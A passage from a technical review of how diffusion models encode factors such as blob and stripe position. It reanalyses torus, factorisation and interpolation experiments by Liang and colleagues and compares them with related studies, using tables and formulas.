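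With a ramp code and an added constant term, the readout is a straight-line function of x, so two training positions determine it. If the task is to report x, the readout is correct at every position between and beyond those two. But it can only learn straight-line functions of x, so it could not learn to report whether a blob is in the middle third of the image, even if it were trained on every position.

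With a circular code, three training positions determine a readout with a constant term, which can fit any single wave around the ring. Zheng and colleagues found that this kind of code memorises poorly and interpolates too smoothly, because two dimensions cannot support a function with finer detail.

**Patches.** Within a patch, the code works like a ramp, but the readout needs two training positions in *each* patch because nothing it learns about one patch applies to the other.

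**Bumps.** Here the result depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the readout has learned to output 1 at two positions, each a distance h from an unseen position midway between them, and should output 1 there too. Solving for the coefficients gives

output = 2 exp(−h²/8s²) / (1 + exp(−h²/2s²))

| Distance h to the nearest training position, in units of s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
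| Output (target 1) | 1.10 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The readout works well at missing positions up to about two bump widths from the nearest training position, then gets worse quickly. Only the ratio h/s matters, so doubling the bump width doubles the size of the gap over which the readout works. Training positions further away help only to a limited extent. When s = 1 and training includes every position except 13 to 19, more than half of the squared length of the code for position 16 lies in directions that no training position uses.

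Varying the width of the missing range should therefore distinguish the codes. One-hot labels should fail as soon as a single position is missing, a ramp should be unaffected, and a bump code should get gradually worse as the gap widens. Liang and colleagues report this gradual worsening in their tests with gaps of different widths. A real network has nonlinear layers after the one under study, so these predictions are only a guide.

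The width also involves a trade-off, because narrower bumps let a readout fit sharper detail at the training positions but carry less over to the positions in between. Zheng and colleagues relate a linear model's ability to memorise to the *stable rank* of the code (the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix of code vectors, divided by the largest of them), and its ability to generalise to how well the code preserves distances. Their formula gives a stable rank of 6.4 for the bump code with s = 1, compared with 32 for one-hot labels and 2 for the circle.

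Drawing an image is harder for a linear readout than reporting a position, because the image it outputs is a weighted sum of the training images. If it has seen stripes only at x = 14 and x = 18, its output for x = 16 is two faint stripes at 14 and 18. This happens even with the ramp, which would report the position correctly. To draw one stripe at 16, the network needs an operation that works the same way at every position, such as convolution, or another nonlinear step. Liang and colleagues (2025) report follow-up experiments on rotated handwritten digits in which trained networks also produced superpositions of memorised patterns, both when interpolating and when extrapolating in a single factor.

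### What "not fully continuous" means

Liang and colleagues describe the codes in their diffusion models with several phrases that refer to different properties. The abstract of the 2024 paper calls the representations "factorized but not fully continuous", while the version on the conference website calls them "semi-continuous" and "not aligned for different values of the same feature".

"Not aligned" is the most specific phrase. A code that is not aligned can still be connected and smooth, as the bump code is. But the test behind the phrase compares the planes that contain the code for y at different values of x. If those planes differ, the code for y depends on x, which is coupling by the definition used here. The test therefore doesn't isolate the alignment of a single factor's code.

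The term "semi-continuous" fits the bump code best, and it need not imply a gap anywhere. Liang and colleagues compare the values of a factor to "categorical variables with nonzero overlaps between neighboring categories", which describes a code that is ordered locally but has no relation between distant values. They call the result "hyper-factorized" because different values of the same factor are nearly orthogonal, as different factors are.

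The paper uses "not fully continuous" to make two different claims, and evidence for one does not support the other. For the model trained on every position, it means that the representations of different values are nearly orthogonal, and so not aligned. For models trained with a range of positions missing, it means that the models interpolate poorly, and the appendix adds that the representation becomes more disconnected as the missing range widens. This second claim is about a lack of connectedness, which resembles the patch code.

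### Continuity without factorisation, and the reverse

A representation can be factorised without being continuous, and continuous without being factorised. All four combinations are possible for the wrapped 32 × 32 grid, as these examples and their interaction shares show:

| | Continuous | Category-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Factorised** | a circle for x and a circle for y (0%) | 32 one-hot units for x and 32 for y (0%) |
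| **Coupled** | one bump unit for each of the 1,024 positions, with s = 1 (73%) | one one-hot unit for each of the 1,024 positions (94%) |

The coupled bump code has the same activity pattern as the picture of the blob, so its interaction share equals that of the pixels.

Trained networks can produce the first combination. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, 2025) studied networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, so each number runs around a ring. In a network that received the codes for a and b side by side, the first four principal components of a group of units each explained about a quarter of the variance, as in a Clifford torus. Other networks added the two circles in the same plane and produced a disc, which is additive and smooth but not factorised.

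The two properties also affect learning differently. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for the average error of a simple linear readout on yes-or-no tasks that depend on several factors:

error = (1/π) · arctan √(π/(2pc²·PR) + 1/F + 1/G − 1)

Here p is the number of training examples, PR is the effective dimension, and c measures the overall correlation between single units and the factors. F is high when different factors have separate directions of equal variance, and G is high when noise stays out of those directions. More examples shrink only the first term, so poor factorisation limits accuracy however many examples there are. Effective dimension and correlation matter most when examples are few. The formula assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the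 training examples, so it doesn't apply to a range of positions left out of training.

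## What the torus experiment found inside a diffusion model

Liang and colleagues ran four checks on the cloud of 1,024 layer-4 activation vectors from a blob model trained on wrapped images. They examined the cloud's topology, measured how many directions it fills, tested whether the codes for x and y lie at right angles, and tested whether the code for one coordinate stays the same when the other changes.

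The first three results broadly fit a factorised torus, but the fourth does not. Liang and colleagues explain the mismatch by calling the representation "hyper-factorised". A simpler explanation is that the layer partly couples x and y, and their published results can't rule this out.

### Counting holes

*Persistent homology* is a method for finding the holes in a cloud of points. It grows a ball around each of the 1,024 vectors, all at the same rate. When two balls touch, it links their centres. When three centres are all linked to each other, it fills in the triangle between them, and when four are, it fills in the solid. As the balls grow, separate points join into larger pieces, chains of links close into loops, and triangles close around hollow spaces. Further growth eventually fills the loops and hollow spaces. A persistence diagram plots the ball size at which each feature appears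 against the size at which it disappears. Short-lived features are usually accidents of sampling, while long-lived ones describe the shape.

Counting the long-lived features gives three ranks: the number of separate pieces (H0), independent loops (H1) and enclosed hollows (H2). A flat sheet has ranks 1, 0, 0. A cylinder, which wraps in only one direction, has 1, 1, 0. A torus has 1, 2, 1 because it is one piece, has one loop around the hole and another around the tube, and encloses the hollow inside the tube. The Clifford torus has the same ranks.

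Liang and colleagues found ranks 1, 2, 1 in their trained model, so the network had not learned the flat grid that autoencoders learned in earlier wrapped worlds. It probably learned to close the loops from the pictures, since a standard positional encoding gives positions 1 and 32 quite different codes.

A shape can have these ranks without being a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, compared a torus with a sphere that has two circles attached at a single point, like a head with two ears. This shape also has one piece, two loops and one hollow, and its persistence diagram shows the same long-lived features. To tell the two shapes apart, Ivshina and colleagues computed the *cup-length*, which depends on how the loops fit together. On a torus, the two loops combine to account for the two-dimensional surface, which gives a cup-length of 2. The ears of the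 other shape have no such relation to its sphere, so its cup-length is 1.

This is a minor worry for the blob model, because the experimenters know what the points represent. If nearby positions always produce nearby vectors, and no two positions produce the same vector, the cloud of vectors for wrapped positions must be a torus. The raw pictures also meet both conditions, so they form a torus too, even though their pixels are strongly coupled. The ranks therefore show that the network kept the positions apart and joined the edges, but not whether it separated x from y.

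### Seven dimensions

The effective dimension is 4 for an ideal Clifford torus and 2.4 for the ordinary torus described earlier, with radii 2 and 1. Liang and colleagues found that this number rose and then fell during training, settling near 7 after about 200 epochs (passes through the training data).

Seven is well above the value for either torus. However, as training went on, four components became steadily more prominent in the PCA spectrum, which lists the variance along each principal component. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign of a four-dimensional torus. When they plotted the cloud along these components, they found one ring in components 1 and 3 and another in components 2 and 4. By the end of training, the plots resembled projections of a Clifford torus.

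If the top four components had equal variance and the remaining variance were spread thinly over many directions, an effective dimension of 7 would mean that about a quarter of the variance lies outside the top four. That quarter could be noise, finer detail about x and y separately, or interaction between them. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the spectrum alone, because it gives only the variance of each component, not what the component depends on.

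### Testing the rings

To examine the geometry more directly, Liang and colleagues borrowed two tests from neuroscience. Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) devised the tests in *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* for a network of 100 units that received two tilted lines one after the other and later had to output both orientations. A line looks the same after half a turn, so the possible orientations form a circle, and the possible pairs of orientations form a torus. Cueva and colleagues needed the tests because topology alone cannot distinguish the two tori.

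Both tests divide the torus into rings. When x is fixed at 5 and y runs through its 32 values, the activation vector traces a closed curve, called the y ring at x = 5. There are 32 y rings, one for each x, and 32 x rings, one for each y. The first two principal components of a ring span the plane that fits it best.

The *orthogonality test* measures the angles between the principal components of a randomly chosen y ring and those of a randomly chosen x ring. In a Clifford torus, these angles are all 90°.

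The *parallelism test* compares two rings of the same sort, such as the y rings at x = 5 and x = 16. Let P be the matrix whose two columns are the principal components of one ring, and let h be a principal component of the other, scaled to length 1. The projection of h onto the first ring's plane is PPᵀh, and the part that the projection misses has squared length

r = ‖h − PPᵀh‖²

If h lies in the plane, r is 0, and if h is perpendicular to it, r is 1. In a Clifford torus, r is 0 for every pair of y rings and every pair of x rings, and the same formula gives 1 when it compares a y ring with an x ring.

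The memory network passed both tests. The angles between the planes for the two orientations clustered around 90°, and r was near 0 for rings of the same sort. The network's effective dimension was close to 4, and four components explained 93% of the variance. Cueva and colleagues obtained similar results with other activation functions, noise levels and training algorithms.

The diffusion model passed only one of the tests. Its x rings and y rings lay in mostly orthogonal planes, as in a Clifford torus. But the y rings at different values of x were not parallel to each other, and neither were the x rings at different values of y. These last two results matched neither a Clifford torus nor an ordinary one. They were most similar to the result of comparing a ring around an ordinary torus's hole with a ring around its tube.

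### The hyper-factorised reading

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes different values of x "in an almost orthogonal, as opposed to parallel, fashion", and does the same for y. This extra separation would explain why the effective dimension is higher than 4. They expect to find similar codes in models trained on their other blob datasets.

The orthogonality result is good evidence against an ordinary torus, and it fits a layer that keeps x and y largely separate. The second half of the claim has a problem, because the parallelism test compares the codes for y at different values of x, not the codes for different values of x.

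If the representation has the additive form m + a(x) + b(y), the y ring at x = 5 consists of the 32 points m + a(5) + b(y). PCA first subtracts the ring's mean, which removes m and a(5) and leaves only the variation in b(y). Subtracting the mean of the y ring at x = 16 leaves the same variation, so the two rings have the same plane and r is 0.

This argument holds for any a(x). The y rings would be parallel whether the vectors a(5) and a(16) were almost identical or perpendicular. Even the most category-like factorised code, with 32 one-hot units for x beside 32 for y, has identical y rings at every x. Unless noise caused it, a failed parallelism test is therefore evidence of an interaction term, meaning that the code for y changes with x, and not evidence that the values of x have become categories.

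The measured similarity to an ordinary torus also gives little support to "almost orthogonal". On that torus, a ring around the tube lies in a plane containing the vertical direction and one horizontal direction, while a ring around the hole lies in a horizontal plane. The two planes therefore share a line, and r averages 0.5. Cueva and colleagues use the ordinary torus as their example of a shape that does not keep the two variables in orthogonal subspaces. Two planes chosen at random in a seven-dimensional space have an average r of 0.71, so planes with an r of 0.5 overlap more than expected by chance.

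The effective dimension of 7 is another problem for the hyper-factorised reading. It would be close to 62 if the 32 values of x had nearly orthogonal codes and the 32 values of y did too. If x and y instead have equal codes side by side, each code has an effective dimension of only about 3.5. For bump codes, that corresponds to a width s of about 2.15 pixels, and the codes for positions six pixels apart would still have a similarity of 0.38. Only values much further apart would have nearly orthogonal codes.

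### A coupled code that fits the same results

A coupled code can produce the whole pattern. One example is the conjunctive bump code from the previous section, which has one unit for each of the 1,024 positions, with the bumps widened to s = 3.8 pixels. The activity of these units is a blurred picture of the blob, nearly four times as wide as the real one, and this activity has an effective dimension of 6.9.

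The table compares this code with the two ideal tori and with a factorised code of almost the same effective dimension. The factorised code consists of separate bump codes for x and y, with s = 2.15. The values for the four ideal codes come from evaluating their formulas on a noise-free 32 × 32 grid. For the ring tests, the table gives the average r, excluding comparisons of a ring with itself.

| | Clifford torus | Ordinary torus | Separate bump codes for x and y | Conjunctive bump code | Trained model |
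|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homology ranks | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Effective dimension | 4 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 6.9 | about 7 |
| Variance in top four components | 100% | 100% | 71% | 72% | four prominent |
| x rings against y rings (1 = orthogonal) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | mostly orthogonal |
| Rings of the same sort (0 = parallel) | 0 | 0 or 0.26 | 0 | 0.59 | not parallel |
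| Interaction share | 0% | 10% | 0% | 25% | not reported |

The two bump codes have nearly identical PCA spectra. Both have four components that each explain 18% of the variance, followed by four that each explain 6%. Plotting either code along its top four components gives an exact Clifford torus, because those components contain only the parts a(x) and b(y). Any interaction is in the components that the plot leaves out. A factorised code and this coupled one therefore look the same in the prominent components and the ring plots.

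The ring tests can. In the conjunctive code, the angles between the components of x rings and y rings are all between 67° and 113°, so the planes look mostly orthogonal. The planes of two y rings drift apart gradually as their x values get further apart:

| Distance between the two x values (pixels) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r for the two y rings | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

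Neighbouring rings are almost parallel, while those on opposite sides are almost orthogonal. Liang and colleagues pooled random pairs in one histogram, which hides this dependence on distance. The codes that overlap are for whole positions, not for x separately. They are easy to mistake for overlapping categories of x, since in both cases neighbours overlap and distant values do not.

The conjunctive code is only an example, and the trained layer may well contain something else, such as a mixture of separate codes and conjunctive units, which could also fit the published results. The example is far from fully coupled, since the additive part accounts for 75% of its variance. But it does not meet the additive definition, so a later layer could not change one x to another by adding a fixed vector.

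A blob model may couple the coordinates because each pixel of a blob depends on x and y jointly, so the network has to combine them somewhere. Layer 4 may already do part of this. Cueva and colleagues saw a similar effect in their memory network, which had to output each line's orientation separately. When it also had to output whether the second line was clockwise or anticlockwise from the first, which depends on both orientations, the two orientation subspaces moved somewhat away from right angles.

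### Could noise explain it?

Noise is the main alternative explanation for the apparent interaction. Each of the 1,024 vectors comes from a separately generated image, so random sampling can make two rings look different even if the underlying code is additive, though how much this matters depends on the code.

With one-hot units, the 31 directions in which a ring varies all have equal variance. The choice of the top two is arbitrary, so even slight noise can produce a different plane for each ring. A very category-like code could therefore fail the parallelism test without any systematic interaction. This is the best defence of the hyper-factorised reading, but such a code would have an effective dimension of about 62, not 7.

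At the other extreme, a Clifford torus with about 24% of its variance in noise spread over many directions has an effective dimension of 7. But each ring has 32 points, enough to locate its plane fairly accurately, so r should stay at roughly 0.1 or below if the noise is independent from one position to the next. The separate bump codes in the table are also fairly robust to noise, because the top two directions of each ring have almost three times as much variance as the next two. Noise would have to be large, or concentrated in a few directions, to explain the failed test.

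### The deciding measurement

Measuring the interaction share is the most direct way to choose between the readings. Liang and colleagues do not report it, but calculating it requires only averages over the recorded vectors and no new training.

With only one vector for each position, noise would count as interaction. The noisy Clifford torus described above has a raw interaction share of about 23%, close to the conjunctive code's 25%. The solution is to generate every position twice, with different starting noise, and compute the interaction term separately for each set. The average dot product between the two versions then estimates the real interaction, because independent noise cancels out. An additive code should give a value near zero, and the conjunctive example should still give 25% once the noise variance is excluded from the total.

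The components after the top four offer a quicker check. In the separate bump codes, each of the next four is a wave in x alone or y alone, with two cycles around the ring. In the conjunctive code, they are products such as cos u cos v, which depend on both coordinates. Plotting each component over the 32 × 32 grid would show stripes for the separate codes and a chequered pattern for the conjunctive code, though components with equal variance could mix and blur the patterns.

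The similarities between the vectors a(x) can show whether the values of x behave like categories, which is a separate question from whether there is a substantial interaction term. A layer could have both a smooth code for x and a substantial interaction term. "Hyper-factorised" would then be wrong because the code would be neither categorical nor fully factorised.

### The earlier experiment with uneven data

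The same group had earlier leaned towards the opposite conclusion. In their workshop paper, Liang and colleagues trained models on blobs that were not wrapped and whose positions were spaced more finely in x than in y. In one dataset, x varied in steps of a tenth of a pixel and y in whole pixels, which gives 320 × 32 = 10,240 images. In a milder version, y varied in steps of half a pixel.

Liang and colleagues had found in earlier runs that models learn faster from more finely spaced data. They therefore expected a network that learned x and y independently to learn x, the more finely spaced coordinate, faster. Instead, the models generally placed blobs more accurately in y than in x. A coordinate counted as correct if it was less than one pixel off. A second measure, how well each coordinate could be predicted from the internal representation, rose and fell together for x and y. The researchers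 suggested that the model might have learned a coupled representation.

The accuracy result is weak evidence for a factorised code. The finer spacing gave the network more distinct values of x, but not more data about x. Any one-pixel-wide band of x or y values contains 10 × 32 = 320 images. The images in a y band all have the same y, while those in an x band are split among ten x values. This could easily make y simpler for a network to learn, with or without a factorised code.

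The x and y coordinates can also improve together for reasons unrelated to how layer 4 represents them at the end of training. Early in training, the models often drew no blob, or several. The program then used the centre of mass of the whole image as the position, which tends to make both coordinates wrong. Once the network learns to draw a single blob, both can improve, which couples their learning curves.

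### What UMAP pictures can hide

The second measure has a different weakness. Liang and colleagues first used UMAP, a program for visualising high-dimensional data, to reduce each activation vector to three numbers. They then fitted regressions to predict x and y from those numbers rather than from the activations themselves.

UMAP finds the nearest neighbours of every point and arranges the points in a low-dimensional picture so that neighbours stay close. Lin and Kriegeskorte group it with other visualisation methods that focus on neighbourhood relations. It does not aim to preserve angles or long distances, which are exactly what distinguish a factorised code from a coupled one. This can mislead in several ways:

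- A coupled code can look like a neat sheet. In the conjunctive bump code for unwrapped positions, each position has the right neighbours, so UMAP may unroll the code into something close to a flat square. Linear regression would then recover x and y well, however large the interaction share.
- A fold or twist in the picture can lower the scores for x and y together, even if the activations have not changed. Scores that move in step may therefore reflect the quality of the picture as much as the representation.
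- A connected code can appear broken. UMAP links each point to a limited number of neighbours. If the code is stretched in one region, the points on each side may find all their neighbours on their own side, and the picture can show a gap in an unbroken curve.

The last problem affects the main paper's claim that the representation becomes more disconnected as the missing range widens. Liang and colleagues illustrate this claim with UMAP pictures for gaps of 1, 3.5 and 8 pixels. The pictures may be right, but distances between the original vectors would be better evidence. The torus tests avoid these problems because they use PCA, which rotates and projects the data without bending it.

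The uneven-data and torus results are therefore less contradictory than they first appear. *Factorization and Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Liang, 2024), a thesis that draws on both studies, presents the earlier finding as one about learning speed. Overall learning rates depend on data density, but the rates for the separate factors do not. The thesis also describes the learned representations as factorised. These two statements are compatible because a network can learn two coordinates at the same pace and still keep them in separate subspaces. They do not establish whether the torus model has a substantial interaction term.

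### Related evidence from other networks

No replication or reanalysis of the torus experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026, but later studies of other networks are relevant to the two main uncertainties. One is whether networks that encode factors in nearly orthogonal directions usually also encode each factor in a fully consistent way. Uselis and colleagues compared the directions in which image encoders' representations move when a property changes. Directions for different properties had an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Directions for the same property had a similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55.

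This resembles the blob model, where the factors were nearly orthogonal but agreement within each factor was imperfect. The tests are not equivalent, because different changes to one property can point in different directions even in an additive code. Uselis and colleagues also found that ordered and continuous properties usually needed at most four principal components, and often two or fewer, while discrete properties needed more. At least in those encoders, continuous properties did not have the high-dimensional form that a strongly category-like code would require.

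The choice of layer is the other source of uncertainty. Liang and colleagues argue that avoiding the bottleneck does not affect their conclusions about factorisation, but this may not hold if some layers separate factors better than others. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) examined SDXL, a large text-to-image model with a U-Net, using 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. Its measure of disentanglement was highest near the bottleneck and at high noise levels.

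The torus experiment used the last sampling step and a layer outside the bottleneck. At that point, the coupled part of the code could come from a blurred copy of the nearly finished picture. Measuring the interaction share in each layer, at early and late steps, would show whether the network starts with separate codes for x and y and combines them as it draws the blob.

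## How the models behave on unseen values and combinations

The torus measurements do not show how much the blob model mixes x with y. The images such models generate for values and combinations absent from the training data provide separate evidence. A factorised representation should help a model generate new combinations of familiar values, while an ordered, connected representation should help it generate values absent from the training data.

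Liang and colleagues conclude from such tests that their models "compose well but interpolate poorly". The models compose better with stripes than with blobs, and how well they interpolate depends heavily on the width of the gap in the training data.

### Two missing bands

The main test withholds every stripe image with x or y between 13 and 19, about a third of the set. Plotted by position, the missing images form a cross. Only x is unseen in the vertical arm, only y in the horizontal arm, and both in the central square.

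A coordinate counts as correct if the darkest pixel is less than one pixel off. When a picture is unclear, the program uses the centre of mass instead. This can make failures in the central square look better than they are, because that square lies in the middle of the canvas.

Liang and colleagues compared three training sets. The 2D set contains crossing stripes outside the missing bands. The 1D set contains single stripes at every position, including inside the bands. The 2D+1D set contains both. To produce single stripes without changing the form of the request, they extended the coordinates to a 44 × 44 area but kept the visible window at 32 × 32. If the requested y falls in the invisible margin, the picture shows only the stripe for x.

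| Training set | Vertical arm (x unfamiliar in 2D data) | Horizontal arm (y unfamiliar in 2D data) | Central square (both unfamiliar in 2D data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | y correct, x mostly wrong | x correct, y mostly wrong | both mostly wrong |
| 1D | y often correct, but not x at the same time | same | same |
| 2D+1D | both mostly correct | both mostly correct | both mostly correct |

### What copying would achieve

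Liang and colleagues conclude that the 2D model cannot interpolate, because it misplaces the unfamiliar coordinate. They also conclude that it is factorised and compositional, because it still gets the other coordinate right.

The second conclusion does not follow. In the missing bands, at least one of the two values never occurred in the 2D model's training data, so the experiment with this training set tests only interpolation, not composition.

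A program that returned the training image closest to the requested position would produce the same pattern. The training positions are a tenth of a pixel apart, so for (16, 5) it would return the image at (12.9, 5) or (19.1, 5). Either way, y is correct and x is 3.1 pixels off. In the horizontal arm, x would be correct and y would be wrong, and in the central square both would usually be wrong. A network with a thoroughly coupled code could also behave this way if it defaulted to the nearest training position.

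Liang and colleagues also trained models with a missing band in x only, and accuracy inside the band fell gradually as they widened it. Both an overlapping bump code and copying would produce this decline. A copy is close enough whenever the requested position is within a pixel of the band's edge. If requests are spread evenly over the band, copying would succeed on all of them in a band one pixel wide, 57% in a band of 3.5 pixels and 25% in a band of 8 pixels.

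Average accuracy at each width is thus weak evidence about the code. Accuracy at each distance from the band's edge would be more informative, because copying should fail abruptly one pixel into the band, while a bump code with a width of one pixel should work up to about two pixels in.

### Adding single stripes

The 2D+1D model provides much better evidence of composition. Its training data includes x = 16 only as a single stripe, while y = 5 occurs both alone and in crossings with other values of x. A request for (16, 5) therefore combines two values that both occur in the training data, but never together.

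The network can't succeed by copying a training image, because none has both stripes in the right place. The crossing at (12.9, 5) has the wrong x, and the single stripe at x = 16 has no y stripe. The network therefore has to combine the two stripes itself. The single stripes are the only addition to the 2D model's training set, so they explain the improvement over that model.

Training on single stripes is not enough for a model to combine them. The 1D model typically drew one of the two requested stripes in the right place and left out the other. Liang and colleagues had removed every image in which the two stripes visibly overlapped, even at the edge of the window, so its training data contained no crossings.

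When they put back the edge images, which show only part of the crossing, the model learned to draw complete crossings throughout the window. It was at least as accurate as the 2D+1D model. This is perhaps the paper's most striking result, because the network learned to combine stripes only from examples at the border, while most of the test requests were far from it.

The stripes are an easy case, though, because a network can compose them by adding two images it can already generate. Success on this task shows that the network can use the two coordinates independently somewhere in its processing, but not that it could combine factors whose effects on the image interact.

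### Held-out squares

Liang and colleagues also tested composition in a simpler way, without single stripes. They removed a square of positions from the training data instead of whole bands, so every x and every y inside the square still appeared in training, paired with other values. They tried squares of different sizes, some in the middle of the canvas and some in a corner, for both stripes and blobs.

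A model that copied training images would get few of these requests right, because the nearest training image to a point deep inside the square is several pixels away in at least one direction. But a model with a coupled, smooth map could still fill in a square in the middle, as it could with the hole in the workshop paper's data.

A missing corner is a harder test for a coupled map because there are no trained positions beyond it, so the network would have to extend its map outwards. A factorised network would only have to combine x and y values that each appeared in training.

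| | Square in the middle | Square in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| **Stripes** | accuracy stays fairly high at every width tested | accuracy stays fairly high at every width tested |
| **Blobs** | accuracy falls slowly as the square widens | accuracy falls quickly as the square widens |

The corner result for the stripes is good evidence of composition from 2D data alone. The blob models behave more like networks with a coupled map. They perform well on small holes, especially when trained positions surround the hole, and much worse when the data lie on only two sides.

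Liang and colleagues took their torus measurements from a model trained on blobs, but their clearest evidence of composition comes from models trained on stripes. The behaviour of the blob models is consistent with layer 4 partly coupling x and y. It does not confirm this coupling, because the torus model used wrapped images, which have no corners, and because a later layer could also be responsible for the failure.

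### Blobs, stripes and the amount of data

The group then trained a model on both blobs outside the missing bands and single stripes at every position. To draw a blob at (16, 5), this model has to combine the values it learned from stripes by multiplication instead of addition. It reached up to about 70% accuracy on the missing blobs. Cutting the number of training blobs to 20% of the original made little difference.

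That figure is based on the position of the darkest pixel. Two crossing stripes are darkest where they meet, so a faint cross could pass as a correctly placed blob. Liang and colleagues describe the outputs as blobs, but scoring the shape of the image would show more directly whether the model had learned to multiply.

Single stripes also reduced the amount of data the models needed. For canvases of N × N pixels, the group removed a central square containing 20% of the blobs and counted how many training images the models needed to reach 60% accuracy. That number grew roughly with N² when the models trained on blobs alone, but only roughly with N when they trained on both blobs and stripes.

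This is the saving that the argument for factorised codes predicts. Blobs of a fixed width have to cover the whole area of the canvas, while stripes have to cover only its two sides. The result has two limits:

- If the 60% threshold applies to the whole canvas, as the group's standard score does, a model could reach it without drawing anything correctly in the missing square. The experiment would then mainly measure how well the model learns the rest of the canvas.
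- The experiment involves only two factors. Liang and colleagues call the gain exponential, but the exponential saving would come from adding more factors, which they did not test.

### The Visual Generative Lab

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested more factors and scored a nearest-training baseline alongside their models. Their framework, the Visual Generative Lab, generates simple coloured 64 × 64 pixel images and trains diffusion models on them from scratch. The standard model is a small diffusion transformer with about 22 million parameters that works directly on pixels and receives the requested values as numbers.

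In the single-factor tests, each model trained on 10,000 images. Interpolation was tested at the midpoints between neighbouring training values. A circle counted as the right size if it overlapped the correct circle by at least 90%, which allows a radius error of about 5%. The tolerance was 2 pixels for position and 5° for arrow direction, and the number of objects had to be exact.

| Factor | Training values | Interpolation: model | Interpolation: nearest training value | Extrapolation: model | Extrapolation: nearest training value |
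|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5 to 20 pixels, every pixel | 96.8% | about 70% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | 32 × 32 grid, 1.16 pixels apart | 97.4% | 100% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315°, every degree | 100% | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | not tested | not tested | 52.5% | 0% |

The model scores are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, or ten for rotation. Each of these models scored 100% on the values it had trained on.

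The interpolation scores provide only limited evidence of continuous codes, because a baseline that copies training values also scores well. For position, every requested midpoint is less than a pixel from a training position, so copying is always accurate enough and scores slightly better than the model. The same applies to rotation, where each midpoint is half a degree from a training angle.

Size is more informative. Copying the nearest training size would give an error of half a pixel, which exceeds the 5% tolerance for circles with a radius below about 9.5 pixels. Even if all the model's failures were among these small circles, it would still draw about nine in ten of them correctly. It must therefore produce sizes it never saw, although only between training sizes one pixel apart.

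### Narrow gaps and wide gaps

The two studies' results on interpolation are compatible. In the laboratory's position test, the gaps are just over one pixel wide and the tolerance is two pixels, so a model can pass by copying positions from the training data. In the band experiment, the gap is about six pixels wide and the tolerance is one pixel, so a request in the middle of the gap is about three times as far from the data as the tolerance allows.

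Gap width may not explain the whole difference. When Sethi and colleagues requested positions 4.6 pixels outside the training area, their models placed the circle within two pixels of the target about half the time. Those positions are further from the data than the middle of the missing band, and the data lie on only one side of them, so a model like this might well fill a six-pixel band. The tasks also differ in the objects drawn, the architecture and the conditioning code, which Sethi and colleagues found to have a large effect. Removing a six-pixel band from the laboratory's position data would allow a fairer comparison.

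The models can interpolate between well-separated values, at least for rotation. Sethi and colleagues trained three models on angles 30° apart, with one seed each. At the midpoints, copying the nearest training angle would give an error of 15°, but the models' average errors were 2.6°, 3.1° and 10.6°. A fourth model, trained on angles 15° apart, had an average error of 2.4°, compared with 7.5° for copying.

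The main rotation test also measures interpolation, although Sethi and colleagues count it as extrapolation. The network receives the sine and cosine of the angle, so 359° and 0° give almost the same input. The angles missing from training therefore form a 90° gap in a circle, with training angles on both sides. Two other models were trained with different gaps, one narrower and one wider. The table compares all three models with copying, scored by the same 5° rule.

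| Gap in the training angles | Accuracy inside the gap | Nearest training angle |
|---|---|---|
| about 60° | 100% (one seed) | 17% |
| 90° | 68.0% on average (ten seeds, from 32.3% to 100%) | 11% |
| about 180° | 45.9% (one seed) | 6% |

The ten models split unusually sharply on the 90° gap, which the average doesn't show. They all trained on the same images with the same settings, and they were almost identical inside the training range. In the gap, four had an average error below 2° and were correct at almost every angle. Three had average errors of 8° to 15°. The other three had average errors of 43° to 59°, and one of these drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows in the middle of the gap.

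Models with the same data, architecture and conditioning code can therefore differ in whether they bridge a wide gap. Depending on the random seed, they can perform equally well on familiar angles but very differently on missing ones. This makes it risky to conclude from a few training runs that diffusion models can or cannot interpolate.

### Drawing an unseen value without requesting it

To interpolate, a network must interpret an unfamiliar request and generate the matching image. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to the second ability on its own.

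Deschenaux and colleagues trained an unconditional diffusion model on pictures of a small white circle whose centre was always in the leftmost or rightmost fifth of the image. They also trained a separate classifier to tell the left group from the right. Such a classifier can steer sampling towards one group by adjusting the picture at each step to raise the probability the classifier assigns to that group. They steered towards both groups at once.

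Over ten runs, 78% of the resulting pictures had a circle in the middle three-fifths, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. The training images had no circles in that region, so copying them could not have produced these pictures. About 4% of the pictures contained either no circle or two circles. The same method produced faint smiles from a model trained only on clearly smiling and clearly unsmiling faces.

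This gap is far wider than six pixels, but the task is also easier because nobody requested a particular position, and a circle anywhere in the middle counted as a success. Deschenaux and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably generate a narrow range of values. Their result shows that a denoising network can draw a familiar object where it has never seen one. The network in the band experiment may therefore have trouble mapping an unfamiliar coordinate to a place on the canvas, though the networks differ too much to be sure.

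### Beyond the training range

In the laboratory's tests, the models extrapolated only to a limited extent, but they did better than copying. With all three seeds, they mostly succeeded at drawing circles up to a radius of 24 pixels, four more than the largest training circle, and failed from 27 upwards. For small circles, they succeeded with all three seeds at a radius of 3 and failed at 1. Very large circles became squarish.

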